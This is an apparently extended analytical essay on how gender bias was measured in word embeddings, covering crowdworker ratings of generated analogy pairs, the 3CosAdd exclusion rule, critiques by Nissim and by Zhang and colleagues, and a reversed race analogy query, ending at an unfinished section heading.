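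The 72 appropriate pairs are best read as those whose gender difference seemed legitimate to workers, and the other pairs did not necessarily fail as analogies. A worker can find that "nurse is to woman as surgeon is to man" makes perfect sense as an analogy because the stereotype is familiar, but only one of ten workers called nurse and surgeon appropriate. The questionnaire presents stereotyped and appropriate analogies as contrasting groups, and most workers seem to have chosen between them. A few ticked both, since the two counts add up to more than ten for 22 pairs, including sewing and carpentry.

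The instructions also told the workers how to judge some of the pairs. The examples of appropriate analogies included king and queen, brother and sister, John and Mary, and penis and vagina, all of which are on the list that the workers rated. The two examples of stereotypes were "tall : man :: short : woman" and "doctor : man :: nurse : woman". Of the seven pairs with nine or more stereotype votes, four are about medical jobs, and the only unanimous one, midwife and doctor, is very close to the second example.

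Later research gives some reason to worry about such examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions for 14 language data sets that crowdworkers had helped to write. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a data set's instructions followed the same word pattern, and workers tended to copy these patterns. But those workers were writing new text, and rating a pair leaves less room for copying. In *Exploring Stereotypes and Biased Data with the Crowd* (Hu and Strout, 2018), crowdworkers had to suggest stereotypes that might bias a set of images. At first, 16% of the answers were suspiciously short (under three words). This fell to 5.4% after the researchers rewrote the instructions and the form.

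The example of doctor and nurse can't explain most of the result. Without the four pairs about medical jobs, 25 stereotyped pairs remain, including sewing and carpentry, a pair that resembles neither example. The workers also clearly distinguished stereotyped pairs from family terms such as aunt and uncle or sister and brother, which got at most one stereotype vote each.

Some votes look careless. One worker called "she" and "he" a stereotype, and one said the same of "mother" and "father". On the list from the debiased embedding, seven workers called "ma" and "na" a stereotype, and eight called it appropriate. The paper describes no check for inattentive workers.

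Another problem is that the workers could see which word belonged to which gender. For example, eight of ten called the pair cosmetics and pharmaceuticals a stereotype, although "pharmaceuticals" is only slightly closer to "he" than to "she". A stricter test would hide the genders and ask workers to assign the words to them.

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) used a test of this kind in *What are the biases in my word embedding?* The team included Adam Kalai, an author of the 2016 paper. Their program sorted first names into twelve groups and found words that the embedding associated with each group. US workers then saw the names and words, and said which words people would stereotypically associate with which group. Their choices largely agreed with the embedding. Workers could disagree with the embedding by choosing another group, without having to reject an answer already on the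 screen.

### Whose stereotypes?

Bolukbasi and colleagues chose US workers to keep the group homogeneous and the results reproducible. They asked about stereotypes, which they define as biases widely shared within a group, rather than the workers' own beliefs, because they expected people to agree more about stereotypes and be more comfortable discussing them. This choice has some support from an experiment, cited in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), in which subjective ratings became less biased when workers thought about how others might answer.

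But the questionnaire doesn't include the authors' definition of a stereotypical analogy, so the workers had only the examples to go by. Ellis and colleagues criticized this too, and suggested that future studies explain what makes an analogy stereotypical. They also objected to having only ten raters per pair. Their replication reused the original votes, so it doesn't show how new raters would judge the pairs.

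Before publication, a peer reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, criticized the restriction to one country. The reviewer called the approach "quite tailored" to a US audience and asked for raters from Western Europe as well (NIPS, 2016). The list supports that request, since it includes mums and blokes, and netball and rugby, which are much more familiar in Britain and Australia than in the United States. Six American workers called the netball and rugby pair a stereotype, but readers who grew up with netball might judge it differently.

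The paper also does not report the workers' age, gender or education. Hu and Strout cite a 2010 survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which about 60% of respondents were women and 70% had at least a bachelor's degree. These figures may not describe the people who took part six years later, but they show that Mechanical Turk workers need not resemble the general population.

### What the 19% can be compared with

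The main study has no baseline for the 19%. If workers had also judged 150 pairs generated from an unrelated seed pair, such as "east" and "west", as analogies about women and men, they would probably have called some of them stereotypes too, because people are good at finding reasons why one word might suit women and another men. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how many of the 29 stereotyped pairs to attribute to the she–he direction.

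The paper also generates pairs by parallelogram distance, a simpler score that returned many pairs unrelated to gender. This second list could have served as a baseline, but the paper compares it with the first only by eye. The closest thing to a baseline is the list from the debiased embedding, in which 6% of pairs were judged stereotyped, but that list also came from "she" and "he".

Swinger and colleagues tested whether their associations could arise by chance by randomly rotating all the name vectors together. This keeps the names' positions relative to one another but removes any alignment with the other words. They did this 10,000 times and counted how often a rotation produced an association as strong as the real one. The 2016 study has no comparable test for its generated pairs.

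The percentage also depends on which pairs are counted. Without the 71 that most workers called appropriate, 29 of the remaining 77 are stereotyped, or 38%. According to one of the NIPS reviewers, an earlier version of the paper used 200 pairs and reported 44.3% before debiasing. Another reviewer thought there were too few analogies. The 19% describes the top of one list under one set of rules, and isn't a general measure of how much of the embedding is stereotyped.

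### The stereotypes that the list leaves out

Bolukbasi and colleagues compare their crowd experiments to the two standard measures of a search engine: precision, the share of results that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant items that the search finds. The ratings measure precision, because they show how many of the generated pairs are stereotypes but not how many stereotypes the pair generator misses.

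The printed pairs leave out many of the occupations that lean most toward "she" or "he". Of the twelve that the paper lists as leaning most toward "she" in the Google News embedding, only four appear: nurse, hairdresser, nanny and interior designer. Homemaker, receptionist, librarian, bookkeeper and four others are absent. Of the twelve that lean most toward "he", only architect appears. A longer list includes some of the missing jobs. For example, the workshop paper's 1,000 pairs include curator and librarian, and headmaster and guidance counselor. Other jobs may never rank high, because the method requires a word to have a close partner that differs from it along the she–he direction.

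The authors also collected evidence on how many of the crowd's single-word stereotypes the embedding reflects. They asked workers for words that people stereotypically associate with women or men, and kept the 50 most frequent suggestions for each. In the embedding, 89% of these words were closer to the expected pronoun, "she" or "he", compared with about 50% by chance. The embedding therefore reflects many more of the crowd's stereotypes than appear in the 150 pairs. In a separate questionnaire, the authors asked workers to write ten or more stereotyped analogies of their own, but don't report how many of those the pair generator found.

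## Why does "man is to doctor" return "nurse"?

When Nissim and colleagues ran "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" on the Google News embedding with 3CosAdd, the standard method for three-word queries, they got "gynecologist", not "nurse". In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported "nurse" as the answer to two other versions of the query: "he is to doctor as she is to ?" and "father is to doctor as mother is to ?". None of the three queries could have returned "doctor", because the exclusion rule makes the program skip the words in the query.

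Nissim and colleagues based their critique, which circulated in 2019 and appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in 2020, on this point. They argue that if "doctor" is the unbiased answer and the program cannot return it, it is unfair to call the embedding biased for returning another word.

### What the program returns without the rule

They changed the code so that it could return any word, including the ones in the query, and reran the best-known examples. The last two columns below use the pair generator's score, with "doctor" or "computer programmer" supplied in advance.

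| Query | 3CosAdd with the exclusion rule | 3CosAdd without it | Pair score, original settings | Pair score, no restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer | – | schoolteacher |

3CosMul, the multiplicative variant, gave the same answers as 3CosAdd. The dash marks a query that the original settings can't handle, because their vocabulary doesn't include "computer programmer".

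In an early version of the critique, Nissim and colleagues concluded that the data do not support some of the best-known biased analogies. In the published version, they dropped that claim and suggested instead that the way people have used analogies may have exaggerated some biases and hidden others. They were right to drop it, because without the exclusion rule 3CosAdd often returns one of the query words even when nobody disputes the right answer.

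The arithmetic explains why. For vectors of length 1, 3CosAdd ranks each candidate x by

$$\cos(\vec{x},\overrightarrow{\text{doctor}})+\left[\cos(\vec{x},\overrightarrow{\text{woman}})-\cos(\vec{x},\overrightarrow{\text{man}})\right]$$

Call the part in brackets the lean of x, since it measures how much more similar x is to "woman" than to "man". "Doctor" has a cosine of 1 with itself, so its score is 1 plus its own lean. Another word can beat it only if

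$$\text{lean}(x)-\text{lean}(\text{doctor}) > 1-\cos(\vec{x},\overrightarrow{\text{doctor}})$$

A word that has a cosine of 0.6 with "doctor" can therefore win only if it leans toward "woman" by 0.4 more than "doctor" does. That is a large difference, and even "queen" fails the equivalent test for "king". Its cosine with "king" is 0.65 and its lean toward "woman" is 0.15, so it would win only if "king" leaned toward "man" by more than 0.20. When Nissim and colleagues allowed every word, "man is to king as woman is to ?" returned "king", and "queen" came second.

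The same thing happens throughout the standard Google test, where the questions have undisputed answers. Averaged over the fourteen relations, the accuracy of 3CosAdd fell from 0.71 to 0.21 when the program could return any word. For 3CosMul it fell less, from 0.73 to 0.45. The drop for 3CosAdd varied greatly with the relation:

| Relation | Example | Correct with the rule | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
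| Nationality | Albania, Albanian | 90% | 74% |
| Common capitals | Athens, Greece | 83% | 44% |
| Family | boy, girl | 85% | 33% |
| Comparative | bad, worse | 91% | 25% |
| Plural | banana, bananas | 86% | 5% |

The family words are the most telling row here because they differ in gender by definition, yet without the rule the program misses about two-thirds of them. If it can't reliably get from "brother" to "sister", its failure to get from "doctor" to "nurse" isn't evidence that the embedding treats doctors neutrally. The critique's subtitle, "Man is to Doctor as Woman is to Doctor", is as misleading in this respect as the title it parodies.

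### Linzen's earlier warning

Linzen had found the problem in 2016, in a paper about testing embeddings that did not address bias. Questions in the Google test have the form "debug is to debugging as scream is to ?". Without the exclusion rule, the program returned the third word ("scream") in 93% of cases and the second ("debugging") in 5%. A gender query in this form, "man is to woman as doctor is to ?", gives the same sum of vectors as the usual order.

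Linzen then asked how much of the method's success depends on the step between words at all. He took three skip-gram embeddings from an earlier study, all trained on web pages and Wikipedia, and compared 3CosAdd, with the exclusion rule in place, with deliberately crude methods:

- Ignore the first two words and return the nearest neighbor of the third.
- Ignore only the first word and return whatever is most similar to the other two.
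- Take the step in the wrong direction, subtracting where 3CosAdd adds.

In one of the embeddings, 3CosAdd answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with about 24% for the nearest neighbor alone and about 31% for the method that ignores the first word. So the step usually helps, but a good part of the score doesn't depend on it. This is clearest with plurals, where the nearest neighbor was right 70% of the time and stepping in the wrong direction still gave the correct answer 45% of the time. When the program isn't allowed to return "banana" itself, almost any small step from it leads to "bananas" because the two words are so close.

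He also ran the questions backwards, for example from "debugging" to "debug". The step is equally long in both directions, so accuracy should stay the same if it depends on the step. Instead, it fell by 11 points on average. For US cities and their states it fell from 69% to 17%, which is unsurprising because a state has many cities. But it also fell from 90% to 53% for common capitals, even though each country has only one.

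Under the exclusion rule, the program always returns a close neighbor of "doctor" that the gender step favors. How much we can learn about gender from "nurse" therefore depends on how strongly the step favored it, which the answer alone doesn't show.

### When the rule is reasonable

The exclusion rule fits how people understand analogies and is not a trick to make embeddings look biased. Linzen says that a person who understands the task would also rule out the three words in the question, but he adds that a rule built into the program can't count as evidence about the embedding. Computer scientist Peter Turney's formal definition of analogy also implies that the second and fourth words must differ. Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, include the rule in the formula that defines the task.

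Excluding the query words from the possible answers causes errors when one of them is the right answer. "Eat is to ate as split is to ?" should return "split", but the rule makes it return "splitting". "Berlin is to Germany as Singapore is to ?" should return "Singapore", but it returns "Malaysia". Nissim and colleagues think the doctor query may be another such case. English has "actress" beside "actor" but no feminine form of "doctor", so the answer should be "doctor" if the query is about word forms. Anyone who reads it as a question about society has to say what the unbiased answer would be. If that is also "doctor", Nissim and colleagues advise against asking a program that can't return it.

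Their article doesn't consider that the program has an unbiased answer available, "physician", even with "doctor" barred. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that "he is to doctor as she is to ?" returns "nurse" in the original embedding and "physician" after hard debiasing. Hard debiasing makes every gender-neutral word equally similar to "he" and "she", so only similarity to "doctor" decides among neutral words, and "physician" ranks ahead of "nurse". In the original embedding, then, "nurse" must have leaned toward "she" by enough to outweigh its lower similarity to "doctor". This falls far short of showing that the embedding excludes women from being doctors. But it is still modest evidence of a gender association, even though the exclusion rule weakens it.

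### Gynecologists and their patients

Showing only the top answer leaves out most of what the program has computed. An early version of the critique therefore lists the ten best answers with the exclusion rule turned off, both for the query and for its reverse.

| Rank | man : doctor, woman : ? | woman : doctor, man : ? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | doctor | doctor |
| 2 | gynecologist | physician |
| 3 | nurse | doctors |
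| 4 | doctors | surgeon |
| 5 | physician | dentist |
| 6 | pediatrician | cardiologist |
| 7 | nurse practitioner | neurologist |
| 8 | obstetrician | neurosurgeon |
| 9 | ob gyn | urologist |
| 10 | midwife | Doctor |

The two queries share only three answers: "doctor", "doctors" and "physician". The other answers differ because the gender step runs in opposite directions, which is the only difference between the queries. Every word in the right column refers to a physician or a dentist, while the left column includes nurses, nurse practitioners and midwives. This contrast is better evidence of a stereotype than the top answer in either column.

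"Gynecologist" is harder to interpret. Nissim and colleagues consider it less biased than "nurse", and in one respect it is, since a gynecologist is still a doctor and only the specialty has changed. The word can also lean toward "woman" for a reason unrelated to stereotypes about doctors. Gynecologists treat women, so articles that mention them will mention women too, whoever the doctors are. Word2vec learns from neighboring words and has no separate record of who is the doctor and who is the patient. Training it on a newspaper that interviewed only male gynecologists could still produce a vector that leans toward "woman".

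The same explanation can account for "obstetrician" and "ob gyn", and at least partly for "urologist" on the male side. It doesn't work for "nurse", because nurses also look after men. The verb "to nurse" also means to breastfeed, which may contribute. "Midwife" has a mix of causes, because the patients are women and so are most of the practitioners. All the crowdworkers in the 2016 study still called midwife and doctor a stereotype. They were judging what the pair suggests to a reader, who can't see which of these causes moved the vector.

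Surgeons, cardiologists and neurologists don't treat mainly men, so their patients don't explain why these words appear in the right-hand column. The training text may portray these specialists as men more often. But the rankings depend so heavily on similarity to "doctor" that a word can reach the top ten with almost no gender lean, and the table doesn't show how much each word leans.

### Where "homemaker" came from

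The famous analogy about computer programmers came from 3CosAdd with the exclusion rule, and the pair generator could not have produced it. Many readers have missed the difference between the two methods, and the authors' own publicity added to the confusion. The Social Media Collective blog post *amplifying and neutralizing gender bias using machine learning algorithms* (2016) presents computer programmer and homemaker as one of the pairs that "the program output", along with surgeon and nurse, and brilliant and lovely.

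The post may describe a different run. It also lists the pair "WTF" and "OMG", which the paper's filter would have removed for their capital letters, so the program behind the post used a different, possibly larger, vocabulary. Still, when Nissim and colleagues removed the vocabulary limit and used the pair score to complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", the top result was "schoolteacher". They did not report the result for "he" and "she".

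Anyone can reproduce the 3CosAdd answer. When every word is allowed, "homemaker" comes second, right behind "computer programmer". But the analogy in the title depends heavily on that exact phrase. If the embedding really contrasted programming with homemaking, near-synonyms of "computer programmer" should give similar results. Instead, "homemaker" ranks 165th with "programmer", 13,374th with "coder", 26,117th with "developer" and 56,646th with "hacker". Some of this is due to other meanings, as Nissim and colleagues admit for "developer", which in a newspaper often means someone who builds houses. Other meanings are a less convincing explanation for the drop with "programmer", the phrase closest to the one in the title.

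### Does the pair generator escape the problem?

On 30 May 2019, Kai-Wei Chang replied on Twitter on behalf of Bolukbasi and colleagues that Appendix A of their 2016 paper had already discussed the issue with 3CosAdd, and that they had designed the pair generator because of it.

He is right about the history. The appendix describes the problem, and the pair generator produced the 150 pairs that crowdworkers judged, so the paper's main evidence doesn't depend on 3CosAdd or on anyone's choice of "doctor" or "computer programmer".

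But the paper still uses 3CosAdd in its argument. Its title comes from a 3CosAdd query, as do the examples about programmers and doctors in the introduction, which doesn't mention the exclusion rule. The paper later uses another three-word query as an example of successful debiasing, in which the answer changes from "nurse" to "physician". A reader who stops before the appendix can't know that "doctor" was never a possible answer.

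The new algorithm in effect has an exclusion rule too, since, as Nissim and colleagues note, it can't pair a word with itself. This distorts the results less than the rule in 3CosAdd. A three-word query about "doctor" must return some other word, however poor the match, but the generator leaves "doctor" out if no pair containing it scores well enough. The generator still always returns a list, because it ranks all the pairs and prints the best 150. It would print 150 pairs even for an embedding with no stereotypes.

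One proposed remedy, the optional check described in Responsibly's *Word Embedding Bias*, is too strict. It runs 3CosAdd on each pair without the exclusion rule. With "man" and "woman" as the seeds, queen and king would fail, because the unrestricted query for "king" returns "king". The check passes only pairs with an exceptionally strong gender difference, so it can reject good analogies.

### How the settings change the answer

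Someone has to choose the generator's distance threshold δ and vocabulary size, even though no one has to choose a query. The original settings are δ = 1.0 and 50,000 words. Nissim and colleagues varied both settings for "man is to doctor as woman is to ?", again using the pair score with "doctor" supplied.

| δ | 10,000 words | 50,000 words | 100,000 words | 500,000 words or all 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
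| 0.8 | doctors | doctors | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 0.9 | nurse | nurse | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.0 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 1.1 | nurse | midwife | gynecologist | nurse midwife |
| 1.2 | woman | woman | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

They take this as a warning, since the answers range from what they regard as biased ("nurse") to not biased at all ("doctors"). "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent entry, just outside the 2016 paper's vocabulary of 50,000. With a slightly larger vocabulary, the answer would have been "gynecologist", a kind of doctor, instead of "midwife". The paper doesn't explain why it chose that cutoff.

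The settings change which words are eligible but not their scores, and the program returns the eligible word with the highest score. All the answers in the table therefore follow from a single ranking, which we can infer from them. "Nurse midwife" scores highest, followed by "gynecologist", "woman", "midwife", "nurse" and "doctors". A larger vocabulary allows rarer words, and a larger δ allows words further from "doctor". "Nurse" must be between 0.8 and 0.9 away from "doctor", because it first appears when δ reaches 0.9.

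The embedding contains several words that are related to "doctor" and lean toward "woman", and the settings determine which one the program returns, so the different answers don't contradict each other. This is a problem for anyone who wants to quote one analogy, but less of a problem for the claim that such words exist. The program returns the plural "doctors" only when the threshold has removed "nurse" and the vocabulary limit has removed "gynecologist", so that result is weak evidence of neutrality. At even more extreme settings, the answers become trivial. The program returns "she" when δ is 1.5 or more. It returns "doctor" itself when δ is 0.5 or less and query words are allowed, presumably because no other word is close enough and every word scores 0.

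The experiment is also a slightly unfair test of the generator, which was not built to complete a pair when given half of it. On the Google test, which requires this, the pair score gets only 6% of the answers right with the original restrictions and 11% without them. The article does not include a more direct test, which would vary δ and the vocabulary, generate the full list of 150 pairs each time and have people judge the lists.

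The threshold δ excludes words that are too far apart, but an early version of the critique said that it excludes words too *similar* to the query word, and accused the 2016 paper of skipping unbiased answers until it reached a biased one. The critique's main example was "she is to lovely as he is to ?", for which an unrestricted 3CosAdd search returns "lovely", "magnificent", "marvelous", "splendid" and five more compliments before "brilliant". δ can't have removed "magnificent" for being too close to "lovely". The generator probably skipped it because it uses a different score and avoids repeating words. The published list pairs "magnificent" with "gorgeous", which may have made it unavailable for "lovely". The journal version of the critique describes the threshold correctly.

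### A query run backwards

*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Yao Chong and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest example of how much depends on the person asking. It extended the work on gender to race and religion, using embeddings trained on text from Reddit. The analogy in the title was meant to show a bias against Black people, but the query behind it was reversed. The researchers intended to ask "black is to criminal as caucasian is to ?", but their program searched for "caucasian is to criminal as black is to ?", and they picked out "police" as the answer. Read correctly, their result links "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police", the opposite of what the title states. Nissim and colleagues discovered the mistake and confirmed it with the researchers.

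Nobody noticed at first, because the answer looked right. Linzen's third crude method suggests how this can happen. If a word is close enough to the query word, the program can find it even when moving in the wrong direction, and "police" and "criminal" occur in many of the same news stories and discussions. A query that gives the expected answer in both directions provides no evidence about the direction. Direction does affect the doctor query, since reversing it replaces nurses and midwives with surgeons and cardiologists.

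The answers in the race paper were also chosen from the program's best few, and weren't always the first. Nissim and colleagues found that three of the six answers reported in the second version, which corrected the direction, came from further down the top ten. For "black is to killer as asian is to ?", the paper gives "engineer", which came about fifth on average, behind "addict" and "impostor" among others. When Nissim and colleagues reversed the analogy to "asian is to engineer as black is to ?", "killer" came 39th. The first four answers were "operator", "jockey", "technician" and "welder".

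A third version replaced the examples with new ones that were even harder to reproduce. Nissim and colleagues tried all three algorithms on the same five embeddings, which differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. For four of the six analogies, they could not reasonably reproduce the reported answer, even among the ten best answers. With 3CosAdd, "servicemen", the reported answer to "black is to homeless as caucasian is to ?", ranked 212th on average, and "warzone", the reported answer to "christian is to familial as muslim is to ?", ranked 7,172nd.

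The choice of words in the question matters as much as the choice of answer. One of the new queries was "jew is to greedy as muslim is to ?". The researchers supplied the antisemitic stereotype themselves, so the finished analogy will look prejudiced whatever the program returns. Smaller changes in wording also affect the results. In an early version of the critique, "lawful" ranked 13th for "black is to criminal as caucasian is to ?", but only 40th when "white" replaced "caucasian", although "white" is the more common word and the more natural counterpart of "black".

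By then, the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics had already shown some of the paper's examples to a large audience in the opening speech of its 2019 conference in Florence. Nissim and colleagues ask that anyone who reports the tenth answer to a query also print the nine above it. Someone who reports "nurse" for "man is to doctor as woman is to ?" would also have to print "doctor" and "gynecologist", which rank above it.

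## Does the she–he difference capture gender, or only word similarity?

Both 3CosAdd and the pair generator use the difference between two words, usually "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", to represent gender. If that difference mostly reflects something else, we can learn little about gender from the generated pairs, however people rate them. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the assumption in two ways, and both results support it. But Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) argue in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* that the apparent bias in the analogies comes from the high similarity between the words involved.

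### Ten gendered pairs

For the first test, Bolukbasi and colleagues used the crowd's 100 stereotyped words, such as "sewing" and "football", and 100 words that crowdworkers considered gendered by definition, such as "waitress" and "menswear". For each of ten seed pairs, they guessed every word's gender from which word in the pair was closer to it in the Google News embedding.

| Seed pair | Correct for definitional words | Correct for stereotyped words |
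|---|---|---|
| she, he | 92% | 89% |
| her, his | 84% | 87% |
| woman, man | 90% | 83% |
| Mary, John | 75% | 87% |
| herself, himself | 93% | 89% |
| daughter, son | 93% | 91% |
| mother, father | 91% | 85% |
| gal, guy | 85% | 85% |
| girl, boy | 90% | 86% |
| female, male | 84% | 75% |

"Daughter" and "son" did best on both lists, but each list has only 100 words, so their lead of a few points over "she" and "he" may be due to chance.

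The table also gives some support for using "she" and "he" rather than "woman" and "man". The pronouns, which were chosen because they are frequent and less ambiguous, did slightly better on definitional words and six points better on stereotyped ones.

Similarity alone can't explain these results. What "she" and "he" have in common contributes equally to a word's similarity to each, so it can't affect which one is closer. That depends only on the difference between the pronouns, which placed about nine in ten words on the expected side.

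The test checks only which side a word is on, not how far it is to that side. To check the degree as well, the researchers had ten workers judge whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral, and compared these ratings with the occupations' projections. The rank correlation was 0.51. "Moderate" would be a more accurate description than the researchers' "strong", since many occupations must rank quite differently on the two scales.

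The second test compares the ten differences with one another. In an ideal embedding, the difference between "grandmother" and "grandfather" would be the same as the difference between "gal" and "guy". The researchers give three reasons why real differences aren't parallel: each pair has its own biases, some words have extra senses (a law can "grandfather" an old building), and word counts from any finite text are partly random.

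The researchers used principal component analysis to see how much the ten gender differences nevertheless share. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on, and calculates the share of the total variance that each direction explains. A single direction explained most of the variance of the ten differences. When the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with ten random vectors, the shares fell gradually from one direction to the next.

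The developers of Responsibly noticed that the paper describes this calculation differently from the original code. The paper applies principal component analysis to the ten differences themselves. This analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of the vectors, which would remove the direction they share if all ten point roughly from male to female. The code instead measures each word from the midpoint of its pair. Each pair, such as "she" and "he", then contributes two opposite vectors, so the average is zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

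Zhang and colleagues found that the mean cosine between the ten differences is 0.5. For differences between randomly chosen words, the mean cosine over 100,000 samples was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so the gender differences are more than five standard deviations above the random mean. This fits the principal component analysis, because if ten vectors of length 1 have a mean cosine of 0.5 with one another, the first component must explain at least 55% of their variance.

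Some of the agreement between the ten pairs arises because "she", "her" and "herself" are forms of one pronoun, but this affects only three of the 45 comparisons. The embedding clearly contains a direction that the female–male pairs share.

### What happens when the seed pair changes

A cosine of 0.5 is high for an embedding, but it is still an angle of 60 degrees. To see how this affects individual words, Zhang and colleagues took 320 professions from the 2016 study and computed which way each leans under each of the ten seed pairs. They measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For projection, kappa was 0.45. Only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way under all ten pairs.

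This is roughly what the geometry predicts. If word vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two seed directions 60 degrees apart would give opposite leanings for 60/180, or one-third, of all words, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33. Agreement on the professions was slightly higher than that. Zhang and colleagues also found that the closer two seed differences were to parallel, the more often they gave a profession the same leaning. The geometry can explain the flips without a hidden fault in the method, but the flips make a statement such as "this profession leans male" incomplete without the seed pair.

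Zhang and colleagues give the example of "surgeon", which leans male when measured with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". (They used a variant of projection that leaves the word vectors unscaled.) But "surgeon" flips easily because its projection is close to zero. In *Word Bias*, its projection is −0.048, compared with 0.333 for "nurse". On Zhang and colleagues' scale, "surgeon" is less than one standard deviation from zero and "nurse" is more than five. The pair generator uses the difference between two words' projections, so a small shift in "surgeon" would hardly affect the nurse–surgeon pair as long as "nurse" kept its strong lean.

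Scores further from zero also change. Switching from one seed pair to another moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation in an average of 69% of cases.

Changing the form of a word can also flip its gender leaning. Measured with "she" and "he", "surgeon" leans male but "surgeons" leans female. Across 230 professions, the agreement between singular and plural scores was 0.50 for the she–he pair, and the agreement between scores for a word and its all-capitals form was only 0.19. Zhang and colleagues argue that a reliable measure should give similar scores to the singular and the plural, because the social stereotype about surgeons should be the same for both.

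It is reasonable to expect a measure of stereotypes to treat the singular and plural of a word alike, but less reasonable to expect this of a measure of word use. News stories often refer back to a particular surgeon as "she" or "he", but to surgeons in general as "they". The plural may therefore carry less information about gender, which could help explain why the published list of generated pairs contains only one stereotyped relation in both singular and plural.

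The capitalized seeds "She" and "He" agreed fairly well with their lower-case forms (0.65), but "Gal" and "Guy" hardly agreed with theirs (0.03), presumably because "Guy" is also a man's name.

Their last test used words with a known answer. One list contained 26 animal names that specify a sex, such as "hen" and "rooster". The other contained 58 trait words from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 psychological questionnaire that lists traits considered desirable in women ("compassionate", "gullible") or in men ("assertive", "analytical").

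| Seed pair | Agreement on animals | Agreement on traits |
|---|---|---|
| she, he | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| woman, man | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| mother, father | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| girl, boy | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| female, male | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Because half the animals are female, a kappa of 0.54 means the seed pair classified 20 of the 26 correctly. Some of the errors may come from words like "lion", which can mean the male or the whole species. "She" and "he" classified about two-thirds of the traits correctly, while "woman" and "man" did barely better than chance.

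The trait result is harder to interpret than the animal result. A hen is female regardless of how the news text uses the word, but nobody knows whether that text described women as gullible more often than men. If it didn't, a good measure should show no gender lean for "gullible". Zhang and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that such traits may rarely be mentioned near words like "she" and "he". The pair "woman" and "man", which failed on these traits, classified 83% of the crowd's stereotyped words correctly. The direction evidently works better for words like "sewing" and "football" than for abstract character traits.

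Zhang and colleagues tested whether other formulas were more stable. One, called RIPA, also takes a dot product with the seed difference, but leaves the word vectors at their original lengths. It agreed closely with projection when both used the same seed pair (0.83 on average), and was about as consistent as projection across seed pairs (0.42). Another formula, which counts how many of a word's 100 nearest gender-neutral neighbors lean each way, was less consistent across seed pairs (0.29). So the choice of seed words matters more than the choice between the two dot-product formulas.

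### From "apple" to "apples"

Zhang and colleagues' main objection, which doesn't depend on these flips, is that the analogies may reflect word similarity rather than gender. When they gave 3CosAdd the query "man is to apple as woman is to ?", it returned "apples". The difference between "man" and "woman" is supposed to represent gender, but "apple" and "apples" differ only in number.

They then tried the same thing with 550 word pairs from the standard Google test, leaving out the family words because those do differ in gender. For each pair, they asked "man is to x as woman is to ?", and 3CosAdd returned the other word of the pair for 22% of all pairs and 76% of the plurals.

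Their explanation, applied to the famous query about computer programmers, goes like this:

1. 3CosAdd starts at "computer programmer", adds the step from "man" to "woman", and looks for the word closest to the result.
2. The more similar "man" and "woman" are, the shorter this step is. In the limit, where the two are identical, the step vanishes and the target is "computer programmer" itself.
3. If "man" and "woman" are similar enough, the answer will therefore be a word similar to "computer programmer". It can't be "computer programmer" because the exclusion rule bars the query words.
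4. "Man" and "woman" are very similar. Their cosine is 0.77, compared with an average of 0.13 for random pairs of words, and each is the other's nearest neighbor.
5. "Computer programmer" and "homemaker" are also similar, with a cosine of 0.50.
6. Similarity is therefore enough to explain why the program returns "homemaker", and the answer isn't evidence of gender bias.

They add that the similarity between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" is probably noise, because the terms have no obvious linguistic relationship and neither is common.

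The second step of the argument is correct, and they prove it. But the proof describes the limit as the distance between "man" and "woman" shrinks to zero, and doesn't establish that a cosine of 0.77 is close enough for the limit to be a good approximation. Two vectors of length 1 with that cosine are √(2 − 1.54), or about 0.68, apart, so the difference between "man" and "woman" is about two-thirds as long as a word vector. If that difference is at right angles to "computer programmer", adding it turns the target about 34 degrees away from "computer programmer".

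Similarity alone doesn't explain why "homemaker" is chosen over words closer to "computer programmer". Its cosine of 0.50 with "computer programmer" makes it a candidate, but that isn't especially high for related words, since the 550 pairs from the Google test average 0.62. 3CosAdd adds a candidate's similarity to "computer programmer" to its lean toward "woman", so any closer word must have lost because it leaned less toward "woman". The plural, "computer programmers", is probably one such word.

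For "doctor", swapping "man" and "woman" replaced nurses and midwives in the results with surgeons and cardiologists. The swap would have made no difference if only similarity mattered.

"Apples" doesn't show that the step from "man" to "woman" fails to capture gender, either, because a perfect gender step and a meaningless one would both lead to that answer. "Apple" has no female counterpart, and if the step captured gender perfectly and nothing else, the words closest to "apple" would hardly lean toward "man" or "woman". Gender would therefore barely affect their ranking, and the nearest neighbor, usually the plural, would come first.

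To tell them apart, we would need to know how many of the 550 pairs the program solves without any step, which Zhang and colleagues don't report. In one of the embeddings that Linzen studied, returning the nearest neighbor correctly answered about 24% of the Google questions. That is close to Zhang and colleagues' 22%, although the embedding and the mix of questions were different.

The experiment shows that 3CosAdd returns an answer, often a sensible one, whether or not the query word has anything to do with gender. A reader who sees "man is to x as woman is to y" therefore can't assume that x and y differ in gender. Whoever quotes the analogy should show that adding the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" affected the answer.

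### Does the argument apply to the pair generator?

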